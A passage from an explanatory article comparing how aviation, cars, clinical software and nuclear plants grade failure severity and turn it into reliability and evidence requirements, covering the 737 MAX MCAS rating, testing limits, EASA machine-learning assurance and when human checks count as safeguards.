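Some of IMDRF's examples are hard to reconcile with its rules. It puts software that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose only in Category II, reasoning that treatment is not normally time-critical. But too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar within hours. Under IMDRF's rules, a serious situation also counts as critical when lay people use the software without professional support, which would put the calculator in Category III. Perhaps the working group assumed that a clinic would support the patient, but the example does not mention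 one.

IMDRF offered the matrix as a shared vocabulary and stated that it was not a regulatory classification. IMDRF (2025), a follow-up document on software-specific risk, adds examples that link individual software features to particular risks.

The European Union classifies medical software under a binding rule, Rule 11 of its 2017 Medical Device Regulation. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is Class IIa by default. It rises to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to Class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors bodily processes is Class IIa, or Class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is Class I.

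Rule 11 has no separate scale for the clinician's role. Read literally, it would place the head-scan tool in Class III, because a decision based on a missed bleed could cause death. However, European guidance from 2019 maps the IMDRF matrix onto the rule and places a tool that drives management in a critical situation only in Class IIb, which allows for the clinician's role. The guidance is stricter than IMDRF about products that IMDRF regards as low-impact (Category I). These all become at least Class IIa, so an outside body has to certify them.

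### Nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers start from the functions that keep a plant safe, such as stopping the chain reaction, removing heat and confining radioactive material. SSG-30, a 2014 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, sorts these functions into three safety categories, with category 1 the most important. A function's category depends on how bad the consequences would be if it failed when needed, how often it is likely to be needed, and how much it helps bring the plant under control.

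The guide grades consequences as high, medium or low. A high-severity failure could, for instance, release more radioactive material than the regulator accepts for the accidents the plant's design must withstand. A low-severity failure might expose workers to radiation doses above their authorised limits.

Automatic shutdown belongs in Category 1 because the plant needs it within seconds of certain faults and its failure could have high-severity consequences. A function that keeps the plant safe over the following days belongs in Category 2, even though its failure may also have high-severity consequences. Here the ratings differ mainly because staff have longer to repair equipment or find another source of cooling once the plant is stable for the moment.

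Engineers then put the equipment that performs each function in a matching safety class. A second standard, IEC 61226, similarly rates instrumentation, control and electrical power functions from A to C. Category A covers functions that play a principal role in preventing an unacceptable accident. A conventional shutdown system therefore gets the top rating, although it is at Level 0 on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's scale of AI autonomy. American rules have traditionally used a simpler system that classes equipment as either safety-related or not.

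### What each field rates

The four ratings apply to different things, so an ASIL D and a Category IV are not equivalent grades in different notation.

| Field | What engineers rate | Highest rating | What can lower the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | A failure condition | Catastrophic | Pilots who recognise the failure and act, or another system that does the same job |
| Cars | A malfunction in a driving situation | ASIL D | A rare situation, or a driver who can cope |
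| Clinical software | An intended use | Category IV (IMDRF) or Class III (EU) | Under IMDRF, a clinician who makes the decision |
| Nuclear power | A plant function | Category 1 or A | Milder consequences, or more time to respond |

The choice of what to rate also affects how a rating can go wrong. A software company can lower its product's IMDRF category by rewriting the description of its intended use, without changing any code. For example, changing "diagnoses skin cancer" to "provides information to support diagnosis" moves the product from Category IV to Category III. IMDRF requires an accurate description, a fresh rating when the description changes, and the highest applicable category when a product has several uses. These rules can't prevent a busy clinic from relying on the product more heavily than the description says.

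The rating of a failure in a car depends heavily on how finely engineers divide up driving situations. Motorway driving is common, but motorway driving at night, in heavy rain, on a downhill bend is rare, and a team that divides situations this finely can lower each one's exposure score. ISO 26262 warns against this. A nuclear classification depends on which faults and accidents engineers consider when they judge each function. The designers of the Fukushima plant had planned for a smaller tsunami than the one that hit it.

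Aviation engineers describe a failure condition by its effects, whatever caused it. This lets them rate how bad a function's failure would be before anyone has designed the equipment. But a single cause can have several effects at once, and engineers who test the crew's response to only one of them may rate the failure incorrectly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s had, and in some conditions the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up. To help counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted and at least one sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches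 on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

Boeing rated unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains why. Boeing expected pilots to notice the stabiliser's trim wheel turning, the nose dropping or the control column getting heavier, and to correct the movement immediately. If the movement continued, it expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser, a fault for which they already had a procedure, and to turn off the electric trim with two cutout switches. These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing told the board that it used such assumptions for the flight controls of all its models.

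Boeing had also tested how pilots responded in a simulator when its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. The engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor that might trigger MCAS, because the test concerned the response to the movement "regardless of underlying cause". After Boeing decided in March 2016 to revise MCAS, pilots repeated the evaluation and the rating stayed the same.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with one sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. The faulty reading triggered both MCAS and the stick shaker, which vibrates the captain's control column to warn that the aircraft is about to stall. Other alerts told the crew that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times in six minutes. The crew countered the earlier pushes but only partly countered the last few, and all 189 people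 on board died.

Boeing's simulator tests did not include a faulty sensor, so they produced none of these extra alerts, and the stabiliser trim assessment that the NTSB reviewed left them out as well. On the real flights, the pilots had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first.

The repetition probably made the fault harder to recognise. Boeing expected pilots to identify a runaway stabiliser from *continuous* movement. MCAS moved the stabiliser for about ten seconds, stopped when the pilots trimmed against it, and then started again, so a crew could reasonably think that each correction had worked. Boeing had assessed a full activation of MCAS, but a long series of activations is much more work for a crew. In their final report on the Lion Air crash, published in October 2019, Indonesian investigators concluded that repeated activations without enough correction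 would have raised the crew's workload, and that Boeing should therefore have reconsidered the effects of the failure.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft on its previous flight, with the same fault, and landed safely. But they used the cutout switches only after several activations, then turned the electric trim back on, saw the problem return, and turned it off again. They also worked through three separate checklists. Boeing had rated the failure as if pilots would save the aircraft promptly and reliably, and the NTSB found that even this crew's response did not match the one Boeing had assumed.

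The FAA's first remedy relied on pilots again. On 7 November 2018 the agency ordered the flight manual's runaway-stabiliser procedure expanded to describe what a crew might see and to instruct them to leave the trim switched off. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX had the same kind of fault. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the stabiliser was still set nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact the electric trim was apparently on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The crash killed all 157 people on board.

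The rating set the requirements for the rest of the design. FAA rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic condition, but this ban does not cover major conditions. If Boeing had rated unwanted MCAS activation as catastrophic, it could not have let the system depend on one sensor reading. The reasoning was partly circular, since Boeing rated the failure "major" on the assumption that pilots would cope, and that rating allowed a design that relied on them to do so.

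In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX, taking account of every alert that could accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where needed. The FAA was also to require the same of other airliner makers and tell foreign regulators about the problem. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop methods for testing assumptions about how pilots respond, and write those methods into its rules and guidance. It also asked the FAA to set design standards for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and then require such systems on airliners.

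The board made these recommendations before the accident investigations were complete. Its report examined the difference between what Boeing and the FAA had assumed about crews and what these crews did. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in an NTSB statement that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

Boeing had worked under the FAA's 1988 guidance. The 2024 version puts more emphasis on how long pilots take to respond, as Congress instructed, and warns that the total number of failures may affect how well a crew performs. Manufacturers have to verify that pilots will recognise a warning and can reasonably act on it in time. But the FAA still does not consider it feasible to quantify the probability of a crew error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, engineers may assume that the pilots will respond successfully.

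## Turning severity into required reliability and evidence

The third step of the procedure turns a severity rating, such as Boeing's "major" for unwanted MCAS activation, into requirements for reliability and evidence. In all four fields, worse failures must happen less often. The fields differ in how they set limits on failure rates and in what a developer must do when nobody can measure whether a product meets those limits.

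### How much rarer should a worse accident be?

In the 1960s, nuclear engineers designed plants to withstand the worst accident they considered credible, and set aside anything worse. F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, objected in *Siting Criteria* (1967) that there is no logical way to separate credible accidents from incredible ones. He instead plotted how often an accident would happen against how much radioactive iodine it would release, and drew a downward-sloping line across the graph. Any accident above the line was too frequent for the amount of iodine it would release.

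Engineers now call this a *frequency-consequence curve*. Its general form is

f × Cᵃ = constant

where *f* is the highest acceptable frequency, *C* is the size of the consequence, and *a* sets how quickly the frequency must fall as the consequence grows. Suppose a regulator will accept an accident that kills one person once in 100 years, which is an average of 0.01 deaths a year. The exponent then decides how often an accident may kill 100 people.

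| a | An accident that kills 100 people may happen | Average deaths per year from such accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once in 10,000 years | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | Once in 100,000 years | 0.001 |
| 2 | Once in a million years | 0.0001 |

With *a* = 1, the rule holds risk constant, and the regulator treats 100 deaths in one accident as being as bad as 100 deaths in separate accidents. With *a* greater than 1, the regulator tolerates fewer deaths on average from large accidents than from small ones. Farmer's line had a slope of about 1.5. Dutch authorities later used 2 for the danger that chemical plants pose to groups of people living nearby.

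Supporters of a steep curve usually argue that a count of deaths understates the harm of a large accident, which can also overwhelm hospitals, empty a district and shut down an industry. Critics object that a steep curve leads regulators to spend far more to prevent each death in a large accident than to prevent a death in an accident that kills one person, which is hard to justify to that person's family. Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff added in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) that public reaction depends heavily on what an accident suggests about future danger, which no exponent on the number of deaths can capture. A regulator could resolve much of the disagreement by counting evacuation and economic damage in *C* and leaving *a* at 1.

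### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators use steps instead of a smooth curve. The strictest step, for catastrophic failures, is an average of less than one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. The FAA explains in its 2024 guidance where this number came from. Accident records from earlier decades suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. Roughly a tenth of these accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators then assumed, "arbitrarily" in the FAA's own word, that an airliner has about 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and they gave each an equal share:

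10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The target was therefore meant to ensure that new aircraft would be no worse than old ones. It depends on the guess that an aircraft has 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions. An aircraft with 1,000, all at the limit, would have ten times the intended accident rate. Even 100 conditions at the limit would be too many for a large fleet. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they accumulate 90 million hours. One catastrophic condition at the limit has about a 9 per cent chance of occurring in that time, which is tolerable, but 100 of them would cause about nine accidents, so manufacturers need most of the conditions to be far rarer than the rule requires.

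The table gives the limits for all five severity classes. Its last three columns concern software.

| Severity class | Highest average frequency per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Objectives needing independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | 10⁻³, for reference | D | 26 | 2 |
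| No safety effect | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

For catastrophic conditions, the rule also requires that no single failure can cause the condition, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is. This forces designers to use backups, which make the required failure rate easier to support with evidence. Suppose each of two separate channels fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate engineers can check with enough operating experience. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in ten billion. But if just 1 per cent of failures disable both channels at once, the combined rate rises to one in ten million, a thousand times higher. Hidden failures are also dangerous, because the aircraft may fly for months with a dead backup. In 2024 the FAA added limits on hidden failures to its rule.

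### Levels of checking for software

Two identical computers running the same program give no protection against a mistake in the program, because both will run the same faulty code. Software also doesn't wear out, so engineers can't estimate its failure rate from worn parts. Aviation regulators therefore require more rigorous development work for software whose failure would be more severe. The standard for this work is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued in 2011. The worst failure condition the software could contribute to determines its level, and the developer must meet the number of objectives the table gives for that level. One objective is to show that tests cover the software's requirements.

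The number of objectives more than doubles between Level D and Level C, but Level A has only two more than Level B. Levels A and B differ more in who checks the work. At Level A, someone other than the author has to verify the work for 30 of the 71 objectives, compared with 18 at Level B. This person can be a colleague at the same company.

The tests also become more demanding. Suppose a program deploys an engine's thrust reversers if the pilot has pulled the lever *and* the wheels are on the ground. A reverser that deploys in flight can destroy the aircraft, as one did to a Lauda Air 767 in 1991. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program at least once. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Two tests can achieve this, one with the lever pulled on the ground and one with neither condition true, but a program with "or" mistakenly written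 for "and" would pass both. At Level A, the developer must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This requires a test with the lever pulled in flight, which would expose the mistake.

None of this gives a dependable estimate of how often software will fail. DO-178C warns that a software level does not imply a failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI statistically, notes that software levels derive from requirements for the whole system, and takes aviation as proof that regulators can verify numerical safety thresholds for very complex systems. That is a fair description of how engineers treat valves and generators, but for software, regulators accept careful work in place of a number. Decades of safe flying suggest that this is a good substitute, though it can miss errors in the specification itself. MCAS did what Boeing had specified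 when it received a false reading, so testing the code more thoroughly against the specification would not have prevented the crashes.

### What a higher grade requires elsewhere

*Cars.* ISO 26262 lists methods for each stage of development and marks each as highly recommended, recommended or neither, depending on the ASIL. The test that caught the wrong "or" is recommended for grades A to C and highly recommended for D. The standard also sets targets for random hardware failures, such as fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour for an ASIL D safety goal. At that limit, a million cars each driven 300 hours a year would have about three such failures annually. For ASIL D, the people who do the final safety assessment must be independent of the team's management and of the decision to release the product. A carmaker may also split an ASIL D requirement between two elements that each meet ASIL B, if it can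 show that the elements are sufficiently independent.

No American law requires any of this. Carmakers certify their own models against federal standards that do not include ISO 26262, so regulators may not look closely at the safety analysis until something has gone wrong. That examination can happen earlier under European type approval. For a Level 3 motorway feature such as Motorway Pilot, UN Regulation 157 requires the maker to submit its safety analysis for audit and the car for track and road tests. An outsider could then find a mistake before customers do, but only if the tests resemble real driving. Volkswagen obtained European approval for diesel cars whose software recognised the emissions test and behaved differently on the road.

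*Clinical software.* The FDA has three classes of device. Most Class I devices need no review before sale. A Class II device usually goes through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. A Class III device needs premarket approval, which usually involves clinical trials. If a device is new but not especially risky, the maker can use the De Novo route, and later products can then cite that device as their equivalent. Viz.ai took this route in 2018 with a program that alerts specialists to a suspected blocked vessel in the brain. Its evidence included a study that compared the program's results on 300 existing scans with those of two neuroradiologists. Makers of tools that flag suspected brain bleeds have since used 510(k).

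Equivalence shows only that a new device is comparable to an older one, so it is a weak standard if the older one was not very good. The FDA asks for more detailed software documentation when a fault could probably cause death or serious injury, and makers have to judge that risk as if they had not yet added any protections. In the European Union, an outside certification body audits the maker's quality system for Classes IIa and IIb and examines the files for a sample of its devices. For Class III, it examines the file for every device, and the maker normally has to run a clinical investigation.

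In nuclear plants, equipment in the top safety class has to work during the accident it is meant to control. Engineers age a sample with heat and radiation, shake it as an earthquake would, and expose it to steam in a simulated accident. They also keep records that trace each part to its manufacturer. A qualified valve can cost many times as much as an ordinary one that looks identical.

American plants once applied this treatment to everything classed as safety-related. Since 2004, the rule 10 CFR 50.69 has let them also consider how much each component contributes to the plant's overall risk.

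| | Large contribution to safety | Small contribution to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | RISC-1: full special treatment | RISC-3: most special treatment dropped |
| Not safety-related | RISC-2: some extra attention | RISC-4: ordinary commercial treatment |

To sort components, analysts use a model of the plant's possible accidents. They assume, for example, that one pump has failed and recalculate how often the reactor core would be damaged. If that frequency more than doubles, they normally treat the pump as significant. A panel of plant staff then reviews the results. This method revealed both overprotected and neglected equipment, and the RISC-2 category was created for the neglected equipment.

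This rule departs from the usual practice of starting with severity alone, so it faces the problem that practice is meant to avoid. If a plant relaxes its maintenance of a pump, the pump may fail more often than the model assumed. The NRC therefore requires plants to show that the relaxed treatment would raise the overall risk only slightly, and to update the model with operating experience.

### Why testing cannot show the strictest targets

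A developer might hope to avoid all these proxies by running the finished product for long enough. The arithmetic is discouraging. If a system fails at a constant rate of *p* per hour, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e⁻ᵖᵗ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than *p*, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system with rate *p* would have had only a 5 per cent chance of completing it:

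e⁻ᵖᵗ = 0.05, so t = 3.0 ÷ p

| Target failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years, so a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the software stays the same, so strictly, the count starts again after any update.

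In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined possible ways to avoid an impractically long test. One was for separate teams to write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Each version would then need only a modest failure rate, as with the two hardware channels. But the calculation works only if the versions fail independently, and programmers often make the same mistakes on the same hard cases. Butler and Finelli concluded that a test long enough to establish independence would be as impractical as the original test.

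Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also published in 1993. They showed that a tester who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees *t* hours without a failure, should give the system about an even chance of surviving another *t* hours. A year of perfect operation is therefore good evidence for roughly another year, but very poor evidence for a hundred thousand years. They thought that mathematical proof, a good development process and experience with similar products could each add to the evidence from testing, but that none could support a claim anywhere near 10⁻⁹.

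The problem is milder for cars because fatal crashes are much more common than airliner accidents. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same formula in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least as safe. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's actual death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. Less severe outcomes are more common, so they take fewer miles to test. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, and fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would show that the fleet's injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

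Nuclear engineers partly avoid the problem by claiming less. A shutdown system acts only when something else has gone wrong, so they measure its failures per demand instead of per hour. The international standard IEC 61226 suggests that claims for a single system containing software should normally be no better than about one failure in 10,000 demands. A tester can support that claim by running 30,000 realistic simulated demands without a failure. If the plant needs more protection, its designers add a second system of a different kind.

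Small studies of medical software support much weaker claims. If a program made no mistakes on 300 scans, the same formula would show only that its error rate was probably below 1 per cent.

### EASA's proposal for machine learning

Machine learning also weakens the substitutes for testing. Under DO-178C, an engineer should be able to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and all code back to a requirement. A neural network has millions of numerical weights learned from training data, and no engineer can match one to a requirement. A research report for EASA, quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), describes the link between requirements and implementation in such systems as "statistical rather than deterministic". *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that coverage tests are weak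 evidence too, because every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage and reveal almost nothing.

EASA's answer is *learning assurance*, which extends the grading of development work to data and training. The developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate and shows that the data represent them. After training, the developer freezes the model and tests it on data it has not seen. EASA also asks for a numerical bound on how much worse the model could perform on new inputs, and evidence that it stays stable in unusual cases. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that testing alone can't meet these objectives, because no finite set of tests covers every possible input. Researchers have therefore tried mathematical proof. A program called Reluplex proved ten properties of early neural networks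 for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Such a proof covers every input in its range, but only for the properties someone specified.

In November 2025, EASA proposed its first rules on AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. They cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them (Levels 1 and 2 on EASA's scale). EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that it classifies a system by its level of authority and also uses its safety impact to adjust the assurance requirements (*Navigating the Runway*). Using both criteria makes sense because authority affects how likely a person is to catch a mistake, while safety impact depends on what happens if nobody does.

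The proposal also initially limits how critical an AI system may be. At the earlier concept-paper stage, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA said it would initially accept no machine-learning component containing items at Level A or B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures, because operating experience and accepted assurance techniques were lacking. The limit falls roughly where testing becomes impractical, between the 300,000 failure-free hours needed to support a claim of 10⁻⁵ and the 30 million needed for 10⁻⁷. A developer can't avoid the limit by placing the network inside a larger conventional system, because EASA doesn't lower the level for that.

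Safety-related systems may not continue learning in service, because an aircraft whose model changed every day would be flying with unassessed software. The developer can retrain a model offline and release it as a controlled, documented change, and must watch for declining performance between releases.

In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) proposed a similar rule for AI tools that engineers and maintenance staff use on the ground. Under the proposal, a tool might need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. A program that drafts an inspection schedule could therefore need very little evidence at a company where an engineer fully checks the schedule, and a great deal at one where staff rely on it unchecked.

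The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants firmer limits. It told Halldale that human operators must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could appear to give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It also considers systems unsuitable for such work if nobody can follow their reasoning. EASA has a looser requirement, asking for explanations suited to the user and the situation.

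The FAA has started with a real application instead of general rules. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins and the FAA chose a Level D function so that a wrong answer would do little harm while they worked out what evidence to require. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that the FAA approved the agreed method.

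EASA's general rules are still some way from taking effect. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled a second proposal, applying the rules to particular areas of aviation, for the first quarter of 2026. A further proposal for other areas was due in the last quarter, and final decisions on the general framework were due in 2027. On 10 September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* still described the second proposal as a future step and reported that EASA had yet to respond to comments on the first. The industry's own standard for machine learning in aircraft was also still a draft at the start of October, with a target date of 31 December, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). In the meantime, EASA can set special conditions for individual projects, using its concept papers as a guide.

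## Deciding whether a person can count as a safeguard

Under EASA's proposal for AI tools on the ground, a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully checks its output. The fourth step of the procedure is to decide whether a person can do such a job. Nuclear engineers use the term *credited human action* for a human response that the safety analysis relies on to prevent harm. If they credit an action that people can't perform in time, the plant has one safeguard fewer than documented.

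### The time-available test

Before a failure causes harm, a person has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide what to do and do it. The person counts as a safeguard only if

time available > time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act

The time available runs from the start of the failure to the last moment when the action would still work.

Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, with 0.85 metres on each side. If its lane-centring system lets it drift sideways at half a metre per second, it reaches the line in 1.7 seconds. A driver who is watching the road with both hands on the wheel may well correct the drift in time, but one who glances at a phone for two seconds as the drift begins can't, because the car reaches the line before they look up.

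Engineers have to allow for slow responses as well as typical ones. If most crews need nine minutes for a task but one in ten needs fourteen, about one crew in ten will miss a twelve-minute deadline. The NRC has published criteria for judging whether the actions nuclear operators take by hand after a fire are both feasible and reliable. If a crew completes an action once, in a well-lit corridor, that shows the action is feasible but not that it is reliable.

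Having more time does not help operators who have the wrong information. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They had more than two hours to shut a second valve behind it, but the damage was under way by the time they did, and about half the core melted. Part 53, a new American rule for reactors, requires instruments that directly show whether such valves are open or closed (Code of Federal Regulations, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*).

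The person also needs the authority to act. During the Fukushima accident, the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, began pumping seawater into a reactor to cool it. A company executive at the prime minister's office told him to stop because the government had not yet approved. Yoshida announced the order to his staff but quietly told them to keep pumping. The cooling continued only because he disobeyed, and safety analysts can't count on a manager doing that.

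### Nuclear plants and the 30-minute convention

Some reactor faults develop too quickly for operators to respond. In a pressurised-water reactor, a break in a large pipe can empty most of the water from the vessel in under a minute. The emergency cooling pumps therefore start automatically, as the shutdown does.

For slower faults, designers in many countries follow a convention that the plant must stay safe without operator action for the first 30 minutes. They automate any protective action needed sooner. Crews often perform worst just after a fault, when dozens of alarms may sound together, and the 30 minutes give them time to check their diagnosis and call for help. A fixed number also prevents a designer from arguing that a particular crew will be unusually quick.

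The 30-minute figure is too strict for some actions and too lenient for others. Pressing one clearly labelled button may take a minute, while opening a valve by hand in a flooded building may take an hour. It is also unclear whether the 30 minutes run from the start of the event or from its detection. A reviewer raised this question in January 2008, in comments held by the NRC on a paper about crediting manual actions. If the first alarm sounds eight minutes after a pipe starts leaking, counting from the start of the leak leaves the crew only 22 minutes.

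The American Nuclear Society's standard ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), offers a more detailed method. An operator action had to pass the standard's time tests before engineers could count it as a safeguard. If an action failed, they had to automate it or redesign the system.

Suppose a leak starts draining the tank that supplies a cooling pump, and the pump will run dry and fail after 12 minutes. The operators can prevent this by switching the pump to a second tank. The times in this example are invented.

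| Stage | Minutes needed | Minutes since the leak began |
|---|---|---|
| The level falls far enough to set off an alarm | 2 | 2 |
| The crew works out that the tank is leaking | 4 | 6 |
| The supervisor confirms the procedure | 1 | 7 |
| An operator opens the valve to the second tank and checks the flow | 2 | 9 |

The crew finishes with three minutes to spare, so engineers might credit the action, but they should first time several crews in a simulator. If the slowest crew needs six minutes for the diagnosis instead of four, it finishes at 11 minutes, with only one minute to spare. If the valve is in another building and takes eight minutes to reach and open, even the ordinary crew finishes at 15 minutes, after the pump has failed.

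The engineers could then install a more sensitive alarm to save a minute or so, a motor so that the operator can open the valve from the control room, or a larger tank to allow more time. They could also make the switch automatic, which the 30-minute convention would require no matter how fast the crews were. Automation adds risks, since a faulty level sensor could switch a working pump to an empty tank. But for a 12-minute deadline, testing an automatic valve is usually easier than showing that every crew will be fast enough.

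The current edition of the standard, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed October 2024), covers how plants should calculate, validate, track and document these times. Tracking matters because a plant changes over the decades. A new security door on the route to the valve could use up the three spare minutes, even if the cooling system stayed the same.

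### Reactors that do not depend on their operators

Designers can avoid the time-available test if the plant prevents serious harm without human help. American rules now treat such plants as a separate class. Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for new reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Part 53 calls a plant that needs no credited human action a *self-reliant-mitigation facility* and every other plant an *interaction-dependent-mitigation facility*.

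To qualify as self-reliant, a plant must meet five criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*. Three of them concern the same point, that the plant must meet its safety criteria without credited human action. The designers have to show this in the overall safety case, in the risk evaluation, and in the analysis that assigns each safety function to people or equipment. The other two are broader:

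- Credible human mistakes must not be able to disable the safety features, and nobody should have to operate them by hand because equipment has failed.
- The plant must have adequate *defence in depth*, several independent layers of protection, without important human actions making up one of the layers.

At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators reduced it because they thought the system contained too much water. A plant that allowed this would fail the criterion about mistakes, even if it could have survived the accident with no one in the control room.

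The class of plant determines how operators are licensed. At an interaction-dependent plant, each operator needs an individual licence, with an initial examination and regular requalification. At a self-reliant plant, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally licensed reactor operators* grants a general licence to anyone who holds the job and follows the regulation's restrictions. The general licence ends when the person leaves the job.

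Generally licensed operators still have to be competent. Their employer must train and examine them under NRC-approved programmes and report their names to the NRC every year. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators* lists what they must be able to do, including evaluating emergency conditions, directing maintenance staff and notifying the authorities. There must be enough of them to monitor the fuelled reactors continuously. Operators in both classes of plant must be able to start a shutdown immediately from where they work. At a self-reliant plant, this is an extra protection, because the safety analysis has to succeed without relying on it.

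After Fukushima, the obvious objection is that an analysis covers only the accidents somebody thought of. Part 53 partly allows for this. Every plant, self-reliant or not, must explain how its shift staff will get an engineer's help in a situation their procedures and training don't cover. The owner of a self-reliant plant must also keep the design within the five criteria, so the owner can't later add equipment that depends on an operator thinking quickly without also changing the staffing.

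### Checking an AI system's output in time

The same question about time arises when a nuclear plant uses AI. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American regulators, sorts AI systems into four regions by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy they have.

| | AI advises people or works with them | AI makes the decisions, with people supervising or absent |
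|---|---|---|
| Failure would have little or no effect on safety or security | Region one | Region two |
| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region three | Region four |

A tool that helps engineers design or maintain a safety system belongs in region three. Its mistakes could be serious, but the engineers can verify its output before they use it, and the regulators expect a robust process for doing so. AI-optimised control and protection algorithms belong in region four, because a person might be able to verify their output in principle, but not within a reasonable time. Safety then depends on the AI working properly, or on other, more robust equipment that can limit the damage when the AI fails.

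This model improves on the NRC's earlier scale of autonomy levels because severity has its own axis. But it places a system by its autonomy, while the paper explains regions three and four by how much time a person has to check the output. These criteria can put the same tool in different regions. Suppose an AI tool recommends which valves to close. An engineer planning next month's maintenance can spend a day checking the recommendation, but an operator with a leaking tank and five minutes left has to trust it, as if the tool were in region four. The tool only gives advice in both cases, so its autonomy would put it in region three. A plant should therefore classify each use of a tool by its deadline, even if the software is identical.

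The regulators also warn that it is easy to underestimate the severity of a failure. In their example, an AI tool that is not part of a plant's safety systems analyses turbine maintenance data and recommends too little maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip can force the reactor to shut down, so the protection system has to respond more often than it should.

The paper adds that, for some uses, the consequences of failure may be so severe that an operator would find it very hard to justify using AI at all. Where AI is worth using, a simple conventional device alongside it may be the best way to stop an unknown fault from causing harm. The paper sets no requirements and does not try to quantify the risk, so a plant's operator still has to decide what counts as "significantly".

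### When a clinician's review exempts software

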